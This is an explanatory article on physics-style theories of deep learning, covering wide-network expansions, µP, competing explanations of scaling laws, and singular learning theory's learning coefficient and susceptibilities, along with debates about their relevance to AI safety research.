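# Treating deep learning like physics: effective theories of learning and their relevance to AI safety

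## What does it mean to treat deep learning like physics, and who advises it?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind today's language models, image generators and game-playing programs. Its practitioners build artificial neural networks, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They found most of their methods by trial and error, and no accepted theory explains why the methods work as well as they do. Some researchers, many of them trained as physicists, argue that such a theory is within reach and that it will resemble physics, with a few measurable quantities linked by equations that experiments can test. Physicists were already analysing simple networks with statistical mechanics in the 1980s, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work from that tradition. Some of the researchers who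 expect such a theory now want people in AI safety to help build it.

### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, compares the sum with a threshold and passes a new number to the next layer. The number of neurons in a layer is the network's width (n), and the number of layers is its depth (L). Training adjusts the weights and thresholds, which are called the network's parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

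Training usually begins with random parameters. The developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the training data, and a computer then lowers it in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇Loss(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. Hyperparameters are numbers that someone has to choose before training starts, such as η, the width and the depth. A network can reach a low loss just by memorising its examples, so developers care more about generalisation, which is how the trained network behaves on inputs outside its training data.

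Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that a researcher can record every weight, gradient and loss value in a neural network, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But these values are hard to make sense of because there are so many of them and they affect one another. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, uses GPT-3 as an example. Its parameters fill about 700 gigabytes, and someone with that file can do no better than run the model to find its output for a given input. Explaining why the model gave that output is harder still, because individual parameters are the wrong variables for that question.

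### What an effective theory is

Physicists met the same difficulty with gases. A litre of air holds more than 10^22 molecules, and nobody could follow them all. Yet a short equation, the ideal gas law, predicts what the air will do:

PV = NkT

P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. If you halve the volume and hold the temperature steady, the pressure doubles, whatever any single molecule is doing. Pressure is the combined effect of a huge number of tiny impacts, and temperature reflects the molecules' average energy, so individual irregularities cancel out. Physicists derive the law for an infinite number of molecules, but it describes finite amounts of real gas very well. It fails in known conditions, such as in a dense, cold gas, where the molecules attract one another noticeably and the equation needs corrections.

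An effective theory predicts a system's large-scale behaviour from a few quantities and leaves out most of the microscopic detail. Lauren Greenspan, who works on AI safety at the research organisation PIBBSS, gives the example of an engineer who designs a safe bridge without considering quantum effects.

Neural networks already offer a small example. If the loss is a landscape and the parameters are a position in it, the sharpness is the curvature in the direction that curves most steeply. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained several kinds of network by gradient descent on a full dataset and found that the sharpness rose for a while and then hovered near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. A short calculation explains the value. In a bowl-shaped valley with curvature s, one step turns a distance x from the bottom into (1 − ηs)x, so if s is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots by more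 than the last. In a real network, Simon and colleagues explain, the growing oscillations push the parameters towards flatter ground, and the sharpness falls back. A researcher can therefore predict roughly where the sharpness will settle from the learning rate alone. Why the sharpness rises in the first place is still an open question for realistic networks.

### Roberts's argument from sparsity

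One good example does not show that a general theory exists, but Roberts, then a theoretical physicist at MIT who also worked at Salesforce, offers a broader reason to expect one. He starts with why we would expect learning to be impossible.

There are 512 possible black-and-white images of nine pixels, and about 10^154 ways to sort them into two classes. If every sorting were equally likely, knowing the correct labels for 511 images would not help you predict the label of the last one. For the same reason, no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all conceivable problems, a result known as the "no free lunch" theorem. Learning works because the problems people care about have structure; for example, cats tend to have whiskers and pointed ears.

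Physics has the same problem. If every possible group of components in a system of N could interact with its own strength, an experimenter would have to measure about 2^N strengths, roughly one for every possible experiment, and the "theory" would be a list of results. Real physical laws avoid this through three restrictions. First, at most a small number k of components take part in any one interaction, which cuts the count to about N^k. Second, components interact only with their neighbours in space, which makes the count proportional to N. Third, the strength is the same everywhere, so the count no longer depends on N. For a cube of 1,000 magnetic atoms, the number of strengths drops from about 10^301 to roughly 500,000 if atoms interact only in pairs, then to about 3,000 if only neighbours interact, and then to one if every interaction has the same strength. Roberts calls this sparsity,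 meaning that a theory should contain far fewer adjustable numbers than the number of experiments it describes.

Roberts infers that deep networks must have structure because they learn, and he calls on theoretical physicists to look for it "as physicists". That means working up from the weights to the network's behaviour, whereas cognitive scientists often begin with what human intelligence is like. Deriving human behaviour from microscopic physics would be hopeless, because all of biology lies in between, but a neural network's microscopic description is its program code. Roberts's attempt at such a derivation for neural networks became the book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, with Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin.

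The argument makes it plausible that a compact description exists, but it is much weaker evidence that people can find it. The restrictions in physics came from centuries of experiment, and a neural network has no obvious counterpart to distance in space. Roberts also notes that large networks can memorise random labels on pure noise, so their success with real images must depend partly on the images. A theory of learning will therefore need to describe natural data, and nobody has a simple description yet.

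### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors set out a fuller programme in April 2026, under the name "learning mechanics". In the analogy behind the name, training is motion through the space of possible parameters, and gradients are the forces. The paper grew out of a retreat in the Berkshires funded by the AI company Imbue. In an interview Imbue released with the paper, Simon recalled that its main points began as guidelines for a young person entering the field: look for toy models, take limits, study your hyperparameters. The group then decided that each guideline had a decade of successes behind it and recast them as five lines of evidence that a theory is emerging.

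1. Some simplified networks have exact solutions, as the hydrogen atom does in physics. If you strip a network of everything but multiplication by weights, you get a "deep linear network". Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014, under idealised starting conditions, that it learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. Ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complex ones too.
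2. Networks become simpler when theorists let their size go to infinity. In a layer of unlimited width, the theorist can describe the population of neurons statistically and ignore each one, much as with a gas.
3. Some aggregate quantities follow simple empirical laws. The plateau in sharpness is one case, and scaling laws, which link the loss to the size of the model, the data and the computation, are the best known. Kepler and Boyle also found their laws well before anyone could explain them.
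4. Theorists can separate the effects of different hyperparameters. A rule for adjusting the learning rate as width grows lets developers tune a small, cheap model and carry the setting over to a large one. Simon compares this to testing a scale model of a bridge, which helps only if you know how the forces change with size.
5. Different systems often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures, trained on the same data, can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

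The fourth line is the most persuasive, because a developer can check the rule on the next model and save money if it holds. The others have larger gaps. A deep linear network can only compute linear functions of its input, and no general solvable model yet covers networks that are both deep and fully nonlinear. Theorists cannot reliably predict the exponents in scaling laws before measuring them. Simon and colleagues acknowledge recent work showing that the apparent convergence of different networks' internal representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

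They also say that a finished theory should follow from a first-principles description of training, be quantitative, and hold up in simple, repeatable experiments. It should cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together. They want it to be intuitive and to help engineers by reducing hyperparameter tuning, improving tools for designing datasets, and giving safety work firmer foundations. Finally, they ask for humility about where the theory stops working. They expect it to fail for many small or hand-built networks, and they accept this in exchange for a simple account of the rest.

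Researchers who treat deep learning like physics prefer accurate predictions of the average case to rigorous bounds on the worst case. Classical learning theorists sought guarantees, such as a ceiling on the error that holds for every data distribution. These guarantees were informative for simple models, but deep networks' errors are far below the ceilings, so the ceilings explain little. Physicists seldom ask for such guarantees. All the air in a room could in principle gather in one half, and a strict worst-case statement would have to allow for that, but the gas law gives the pressure you will actually measure. A correct average-case theory may still give no assurance about a rare input, or one that somebody chose to cause trouble.

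The authors ask newcomers for undergraduate mathematics, some familiarity with deep learning and a desire to learn, but not a physics degree. They advise running experiments often, since they are easy to run, and including one in every paper if possible. They value a simple insight more than a difficult theorem, though they warn that conference reviewers may prefer the theorem, and they discourage tacking an engineering benefit onto a scientific result. They suggest that beginners find collaborators, try several problems before settling on one, and learn tools that apply to many problems, such as statistical physics and random matrix theory. They also list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within a decade. These include predicting scaling exponents in advance and precisely defining a "feature", the basic unit in mechanistic interpretability, which is the attempt to identify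 the internal features and algorithms of a trained network. The authors call mechanistic interpretability the biology of deep learning and want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning.

### How the advice reached AI safety

There were calls for physicists to join AI safety before the 2026 paper. One of the most prominent, Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), had little to do with effective theories. It argued about who should do the research, which is a separate question from whether the methods of physics suit neural networks. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's behaviour and goals match what people intend, and Wentworth complained that most alignment researchers pick easy problems because those yield visible results. The post proposed recruiting people at roughly the level of a "physics postdoc" and letting them form a mostly separate community. Wentworth's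 evidence was personal experience, including impressions of the participants at one theory conference. A later reviewer objected that the post got the technical background of existing trainees wrong, and that working on tractable problems is often the correct choice.

In *Building Big Science from the Bottom Up*, Greenspan (2025) argued that AI safety lacks a foundational science and that the large AI companies, under commercial pressure, hire mainly for engineering skill. Greenspan wanted physicists and other basic scientists to work on AI by the standards of their own fields, starting with small collaborations that link them to applied researchers and people in governance, whereas Wentworth had wanted separation. In another post, a research roadmap for PIBBSS, Greenspan invited collaborators to adapt renormalization, the set of techniques physicists use to move from a fine-grained description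 of a system to a coarser one while keeping the interactions that matter at the new scale.

In July 2025 Apart Research ran a weekend hackathon on AI safety and physics with PIBBSS and Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to neural networks. The organisers asked participants to start with a safety problem and then look for physics that might help. They suggested five areas: theory for interpretability, the causes of generalisation, mathematical models of data, quantitative bounds on AI behaviour, and the relation between smooth scaling laws and sudden changes in ability. The mentors included Kunin and Eric Michaud, who later co-authored the learning mechanics paper. Greenspan gave feedback on that paper. The people giving this advice know one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people would be.

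Greenspan is also one of the more careful critics of the idea. Greenspan thinks theoretical physicists tend to overvalue simplicity and to treat everything as Gaussian (following a bell curve), which may suit messy web data badly. Their intuitions may work in physics only because they rest on an established body of knowledge. AI has no such body yet, and a young field that adopts one discipline's idea of good science too early could miss what that discipline overlooks. According to the roadmap, "locality" needs a new definition for neural networks, and probably a different one for the data than for the network's internal features. Greenspan also writes that it is unclear whether concepts as abstract as deception correspond to anything renormalization could pick out inside a network. Experiments showed long ago which details an effective theory of a gas can drop, but nobody knows this yet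 for a language model, and a detail that barely affects the average loss could still matter a great deal to the people using it.

Three strands of research have taken the physics approach furthest. The theory of wide networks derives a network's behavior from its equations, first treating its layers as very wide and then correcting for their actual width. Research on scaling laws fits formulas to measured losses and uses them to forecast the losses of larger models. Singular learning theory (SLT) uses the shape of the loss landscape around a trained network's solution to measure how complex that solution is. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed SLT for models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

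## What can theories of wide networks and scaling laws predict?

### The infinitely wide network

Theorists can solve a network exactly if its layers are infinitely wide. The network's starting weights are random, so its output for a given input is random too. Each neuron sums n independent random contributions from the layer below. If the weights shrink as 1/√n, which keeps the sum from growing without bound or shrinking to zero, then by the central limit theorem the sum follows a Gaussian distribution as n goes to infinity. Theorists can therefore calculate the distribution of the network's outputs one layer at a time.

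Training becomes simpler as well. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, write the trained network as a series around its starting parameters θ, where θ* stands for the final parameters:

f(x; θ*) = f(x; θ) + (θ* − θ) f′ + ½ (θ* − θ)² f″ + …

In general the series never ends, every term in it is random, and θ* depends on the whole course of training. At infinite width the terms from f″ onwards vanish, f and f′ become statistically independent, and the details of the learning algorithm stop mattering. What is left is linear regression: training only adjusts the coefficients of a fixed set of functions. A quantity called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) then determines the result:

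K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on example x′ changes the network's output for x. The kernel changes during training in an ordinary network but stays fixed in an infinitely wide one, so a single formula gives the infinitely wide network's final predictions.

However, such a network learns no features. Each neuron's response shifts by only about 1/√n, which goes to zero as n grows, although the n shifts together still change the output. A network trained to recognise cats would finish with the same random internal responses to cat pictures it started with. Real networks do change internally, and Simon and colleagues note that the fixed-kernel theory often overestimates how much data they need.

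### Correcting for finite width

Roberts and Yaida, working with Boris Hanin, add corrections in powers of 1/n, where n is the network's width, much as physicists start with non-interacting particles and then add weak interactions. The first correction alone restores feature learning. The trained network still looks like a regression, but its features now adapt to the data. The corrections accumulate from layer to layer, so their size depends on depth divided by width, L/n.

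The deep linear network, where each layer only multiplies by weights, shows how this happens. Draw every weight from a Gaussian with variance 1/n. This is the "critical" choice, because with a larger variance signals would grow exponentially with depth, and with a smaller one they would fade. Let q be the average squared activation in a layer. The next layer's activations are then n independent Gaussian numbers with variance q. Their average square equals q on average, but it fluctuates with variance 2q²/n. Averaged over random initialisations, q² therefore grows a little at every layer:

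⟨q²⟩_next = (1 + 2/n) ⟨q²⟩

The four-point correlator, which is the average product of four activations, is proportional to ⟨q²⟩. After L such steps it exceeds its Gaussian value by a factor of (1 + 2/n)^L, or roughly e^(2L/n). For 100 steps:

| Width n | L/n | Excess, first correction only | Exact excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 20% | 22% |
| 100 | 1 | 200% | about 620% |

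The first correction captures nearly all of the effect at a width of n = 1,000 but misses about two thirds of it at n = 100. The excess also equals the relative variance of q across random initialisations. The standard deviation of q is about 47% of its mean at n = 1,000 and about 250% at n = 100, so at the smaller width the mean is a poor predictor of q in any particular network.

Feature learning depends on the same ratio. Zhengkang Zhang points out in *Neural Networks, Scaling Laws and Effective Field Theories* that features change during training by an amount of order L/n, and that random fluctuations build up at the same rate. The theory is reliable when L/n is tiny, but the network it describes then barely learns features, and the expansion breaks down when L/n is near 1. Roberts and Yaida estimate an optimal ratio between these extremes and find that residual connections, which add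 a layer's input to its output, make greater depths usable.

It is harder to judge how well the theory predicts trained networks, because the book includes no experimental tests. Roberts and Yaida say they confined them "to the privacy of our own computerized notebooks", since anyone can check a formula with a short program. That is a fair reason to leave out tests of a formula about random initialisation, but it leaves readers with no record of how the errors grow with harder data or longer training. Most of the calculations also concern plain multilayer networks, whereas today's language models are transformers.

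### The limit that keeps feature learning

A network can learn features at infinite width if its final layer divides its sum by n instead of √n. If each neuron still moved by only 1/√n, the output would hardly change, so training has to move each neuron by an amount that does not shrink with width. Theorists call this regime "rich" and the fixed-kernel regime "lazy".

Small networks show the same split. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and co-authors in which a network with 200 hidden neurons is trained to imitate one with three. When the output multiplier is 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the three directions that the target network uses. When it is 30, the loss also falls, but the weights barely move and the network doesn't learn the structure of the task.

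Several groups worked out the rich limit for shallow networks in 2018, and Greg Yang and Edward Hu were among those who extended it to networks of any depth. They wrote the learning rate as η₀ · n^c and asked which exponents c keep training stable and non-trivial as the width n grows. Every choice that met this condition was either lazy or rich, and the rich one is called the Maximal Update Parameterization, or µP.

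Under µP the best η₀ should barely change with width, so a learning rate tuned on a small model should also work for a large one. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training transformers of different widths on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Under the standard scaling the best learning rate fell as the models widened, and under µP it stayed almost constant. They also tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which beat the published results for the original model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the training run.

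The theory does not fully explain this success. It describes the limit of infinite width, but the widths of real models are far smaller than the sizes of their datasets, and transfer is useful only if the best settings stabilise quickly as width grows. Later studies suggest that a few statistics of the weight matrices settle early and largely determine the best settings. It is less clear how to account for depth. Theorists can scale each layer's contribution by 1/L or 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. The two choices lead transformers to different solutions, and Simon and colleagues say it is not yet known which matters more.

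Researchers also disagree about what finite width does. Roberts and Yaida treat it as the source of feature learning. In the µP picture, networks still learn features at infinite width, and a real network is an approximation to the infinite one that takes less compute. Simon and colleagues call this second view the Discretization Hypothesis and say that it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that nobody could get any other way.

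### Scaling laws and their explanations

A network of unlimited width can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so the infinite-width limit alone cannot tell a developer how much a larger model or more data will help. Developers answer that question by fitting a scaling law such as

Loss(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited resources, because text is partly unpredictable. The other constants come from the fit. If b is 1/3, halving the data term takes eight times as much data.

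The exponents are hard to estimate even after training. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the original fit gave a data exponent of b = 0.28, and a later replication gave 0.37. Halving the data term in the loss takes about 12 times as much data if b is 0.28, but between six and seven times as much if it is 0.37.

Yasaman Bahri and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation. Suppose the data lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions inside the much larger space of possible inputs. With D examples, the typical distance between neighbours is proportional to D^(−1/d). The errors of a network that interpolates between examples shrink as a power of this distance, so the loss falls as D^(−c/d), where c depends on smoothness. The loss therefore falls more slowly when d is larger. The same reasoning applies to model size, because more parameters let the network represent the surface in finer detail.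 Bahri and colleagues also identified a different regime, close to the limit of infinite data or infinite width n, where the difference between the loss and its limiting value falls as 1/D or 1/n regardless of the geometry.

Alexander Maloney, Roberts and James Sully solved a model that starts from the statistics of the data. The variance of the inputs along their kth strongest direction falls as 1/k^(1+s). A network with N fixed random features learns a random linear target from T examples. If examples are plentiful, N features can capture roughly the N strongest directions. The variance left over is the sum of 1/k^(1+s) for all k beyond N, which is about N^(−s)/s, so the power law in the data produces a power law in the loss. Zhang later solved the model with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With the best penalty, the loss falls as N grows and levels off once N passes T, as it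 does in practice, and swapping N and T leaves the loss unchanged.

Zhang infers that scaling laws may not depend, to leading order, on feature learning. The model shows only that scaling laws can arise without it. Language models do learn features, which could change the exponents.

### Predicting the exponents

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, made the most direct test. They measured two properties of a text collection. As a reader sees more preceding tokens, n of them, the uncertainty about the next one falls towards a floor as n^(−γ). The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). (In this calculation n counts tokens, not neurons.)

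With P training tokens, sampling noise in a measured correlation is about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance n* at which n*^(−β) equals 1/√P, and this gives n* = P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its excess loss is about n*^(−γ), so

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (machine-written children's stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
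| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The team trained small transformers from scratch, and the measured losses fell at rates compatible with these predictions. Loss curves for different context lengths also collapsed onto a single curve after the rescaling that the theory prescribes, which is less likely to happen by chance than a match in one slope.

However, the prediction still depends on trained neural networks, because Cagnetta and colleagues could not measure γ for long contexts by counting and instead estimated it from the models' losses. Different architectures did give consistent values. On WikiText, the correlations follow two successive power laws, and the researchers used the first. The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, compared with more than 100,000 in current models, so nobody knows whether the formula holds at industrial scale.

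In Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a very different account appears. Liu and Gore argue that the exponents hardly depend on the data at all:

Loss = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/n + c₃/L + E

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. They attribute the exponent 1/3 to softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, because its gradients shrink as predictions become confident. The 1/n term comes from interference between features when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The 1/L term comes from many layers doing similar work and averaging out one another's errors. If width and depth grow together, the parameter count N grows as the cube of the width, so the loss falls as N^(−1/3). With the best split of computation between model size and data, the reducible loss falls in inverse proportion to the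 sixth root of computation, so halving it takes 64 times the computation.

Liu and Gore fitted the formula to published losses from three model families, Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer, and it agrees well with them. The Chinchilla fit puts the best ratio of width to depth at about 64, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. The tests are limited because Pythia covers a narrow range of sizes, the Chinchilla fit leaves out models with too little training, and Farseer's width and depth grow together, which makes their effects impossible to separate. Liu and Gore call the universality of the exponents a hypothesis that needs more verification.

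An exponent of 1/3 for all text contradicts exponents of 0.185 for one collection and 0.141 for another if both accounts cover the same situation, but they may not. Cagnetta and colleagues studied models with ample size and computation but limited data, while Liu and Gore mostly describe a single pass through a huge dataset, where the number of training steps is the constraint. Training identical models in one pass on texts with different γ and β would help decide between the two accounts.

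Other evidence is also divided. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a toy language model that predicts each token from the one before it. The model's scaling depends on its width and on how steeply word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on two real text collections. This supports the view that the data matter. But Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws in models trained on random walks, where the data contain no explicit power law. Since quite different mechanisms produce the same curve, a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them.

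### Average loss and particular behaviours

Scaling laws predict only the average loss over a large body of text. If a model's loss rises by 10 on one token in a million, the average rises by 0.00001, far too little to notice on a scaling curve. But those tokens might include every case in which the model gives dangerous advice.

A smooth fall in the loss can also produce an abrupt change in ability. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time, and a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it about 36% of the time. To forecast this change from the loss, a developer would need to know how the loss relates to accuracy on those steps, which the scaling law does not specify.

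Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model acquires many separate skills, the most frequently useful ones first, and that the smooth loss curve is the sum of many small, sudden improvements. A forecaster who could list the skills and measure how often each is useful might then predict when each would appear, but nobody has such a list for a large language model.

### Two hopes for the book in AI safety

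One reader who summarised *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* for AI safety researchers thought it could help with forecasting. The book describes the functions that networks actually learn, which are a small part of the enormous range they can represent, and the reader thought this might show whether an architecture will keep improving with scale. For example, the theory might rule out human-level general AI from plain multilayer networks, though the reader admitted that few people argue such networks could achieve it. Forecasters mostly care about transformers, for which they rely on measured scaling laws. The 1/n expansion does not supply the exponents in those laws.

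The reader also thought the book might help interpretability researchers choose which units to study. In the theory, a trained network is equivalent to a regression on "effective features", which might be more meaningful than individual neurons. But there are about as many effective features as weights, so a large model would have billions of them. The reader offered this as an idea to test and suggested starting with very small models. They also wondered whether circuits, in which some features are built from others, would still make sense in this description.

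Neither hope has led to a method that people use on large models. The closest follow-up experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits so easy to classify that models without feature learning do well on it. Interpretability researchers have instead mostly looked for directions in a network's activations.

### Has deep learning theory earned its confidence?

LawrenceC (2026) gave a harsh account of the field's record in *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a LessWrong forum post dated 25 April. The title refers to a 2016 paper in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on random labels, and the networks memorised them. Training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels, and one network reached 95.2% accuracy on randomly labelled training images from ImageNet, a large image collection. Theorists had hoped to prove that networks generalise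 because standard training can find only simple functions. But the same networks and training could evidently also find functions with no pattern, so any guarantee that ignored the data was useless.

LawrenceC conceded at the start that "killed" was an exaggeration and that the paper did not address every kind of theory. Dmitry Vaintrob, a theorist, went further in the comments, writing that modern theorists had largely abandoned the complexity measures that the 2016 paper discredited, and that infinite-width theories explain some generalisation. Fixed-kernel theory can explain results on MNIST, and the rich limit, often called mean-field theory, also reproduces the algorithm that small networks learn for modular (clock-face) addition. Vaintrob was more critical of Roberts and Yaida's approach, writing that the fixed kernel with higher-order corrections "still has most of the bad generalization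 properties" of the kernel alone.

LawrenceC replied by comparing deep learning theory to astronomy. By the 1930s, physicists knew what the sun was made of and roughly where its energy came from. Deep learning theory has scaling laws, which resemble the early charts of stars' brightness and temperature, but only a rudimentary account of how training produces capable systems. LawrenceC favoured more investment in theory but thought the learning mechanics programme had lowered its ambitions so far "as to be uninteresting".

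After more discussion and reading, LawrenceC reported being "(slightly) more positive", at least about mean-field theory. LawrenceC explained in a follow-up post that µP had seemed like one brilliant researcher's isolated success, but now looked like part of a line of work going back to studies of how signals travel through random networks. That work had made cumulative progress and predictions that proved correct in practice. LawrenceC still thought theorists were far from explaining why large networks generalise or which features they learn.

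## What does singular learning theory say about trained networks?

Singular learning theory (SLT) drops the usual assumption in classical statistics that every parameter setting gives a different function. Watanabe showed that the freedom to change parameters without changing the function affects how well a model learns, and he found a number that measures this freedom.

### The learning coefficient

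Suppose a model predicts y = abx, where a and b are its parameters. Its predictions depend only on the product ab, so no amount of data can distinguish a = 2, b = 3 from a = 1, b = 6. A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters has a measurable effect. Any other model is singular. Neural networks are singular for many reasons. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's predictions.

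The learning coefficient, λ, measures this freedom by volume. Take a solution w* and find the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

With one parameter w and loss w², the settings with a loss below ε lie between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), a much wider interval when ε is small, and λ = 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, and a singular model can have a far lower λ. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of bits needed to specify a parameter setting that is twice as close to the truth.

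### Accuracy against simplicity

Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learners. Such a learner spreads probability over all parameter settings and updates it after seeing n examples. (From here on, n counts training examples, not neurons.) The probability that ends up near a given solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the free energy:

F ≈ n × loss + λ log n

A smaller term, −(m − 1) log log n, depends on a second geometric number, the multiplicity m. The learner puts nearly all its probability near the solution with the lowest free energy, so it balances accuracy against simplicity, and the relative weight of the two changes with the amount of data.

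Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 lower than solution B, but its λ is higher by 5.

| Examples n | Advantage of A from accuracy, 0.01n | Advantage of B from simplicity, 5 log n | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | B |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | A |

The switch from B to A is abrupt. At 4,000 examples the odds are about 4 to 1 for B, and at 4,400 they are about 8 to 1 for A. Physicists would call this a phase transition. If two solutions have the same loss, the odds favor the one with the lower λ.

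### Estimating λ by sampling

Mathematicians know λ exactly for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites results for deep linear networks and for a related regression model, and derives an upper bound for networks with three layers. For anything larger, researchers use a sampling method from Edmund Lau and colleagues. They start at the trained parameters w* and let a sampler wander nearby, with a preference for low loss and a pull back towards w*. Then they calculate

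λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

Here β sets how strongly the sampling is weighted toward low loss. You can check the formula on the one-parameter examples. For a loss of w², the samples' average loss is 1/(2nβ), so λ̂ = 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), so λ̂ = 1/4. The usual sampler is gradient descent with random noise added at each step.

### Stages of training

If training resembles Bayesian learning, λ should change when a network reorganises itself. Timaeus calls the study of how structure forms during training developmental interpretability. In an early study, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers and marked a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off. Then they looked for changes in what each model could do. One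 was a language model with about 3 million parameters:

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or more tokens and starts to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | First part of the "induction circuit" forms, and λ falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | The circuit is complete, and in-context learning appears |
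| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

An induction circuit continues repeated text by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. This is a simple case of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of an input to predict later parts.

The second transformer had about 50,000 parameters and was trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. At first it predicted zero regardless of the examples, then it acquired in-context learning between steps 1,000 and 40,000. After that it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. During this last stage, λ fell as many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero.

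Standard curvature statistics did not show the clear boundaries in this second model. Other training runs gave similar stages. But the researchers looked for changes that matched boundaries they had already found, which makes a match easier to find. They did not show that changes in λ cause changes in behaviour. The theory also does not easily explain the falls in λ, because λ rises in the standard Bayesian transition, as from B to A above. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining these falls is an open problem.

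### Measuring how components respond to data

One value of λ for a whole network cannot tell you which part of it changed. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, therefore borrowed the idea of susceptibility from physics, where it measures, for example, how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field. In their version the "field" is a small change in the training data. The response comes from one component, such as an attention head, which is a unit that moves information between positions in the text:

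χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

φ is the rise in loss when only that component's weights vary, and ΔL is the difference that the new data make to the loss. Because χ is a covariance, the researchers can estimate it from samples around the existing network and don't have to retrain it.

They did this for all 16 attention heads of the 3-million-parameter model and extracted the main patterns of variation. The first pattern mostly separated the starts of words from their ends and accounted for 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other. The second accounted for less than 2% of the variance, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest in all four training runs they examined. Earlier experiments had already identified this circuit, so recovering it was a successful test of the method. The susceptibilities had very little correlation with the effect of deleting a head, which suggests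 that the two measures carry different information.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. It measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities into 510 clusters, such as sentence openers and commas in lists of email addresses. About half the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool, had found in the larger Pythia-70M. Two very different methods therefore recover some of the same structure, but the comparison doesn't show what the unmatched clusters represent. The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

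### Choosing data to shape a network

Susceptibilities estimate how a change in the data would alter a network. They can also be used in reverse, to calculate the smallest change in the data that should produce a chosen alteration. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. In one experiment, they changed the weight that training gave to tokens associated with the induction circuit. Setting the weight to zero almost entirely prevented the circuit's induction heads from forming. Multiplying it by four made them form sooner, and these models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

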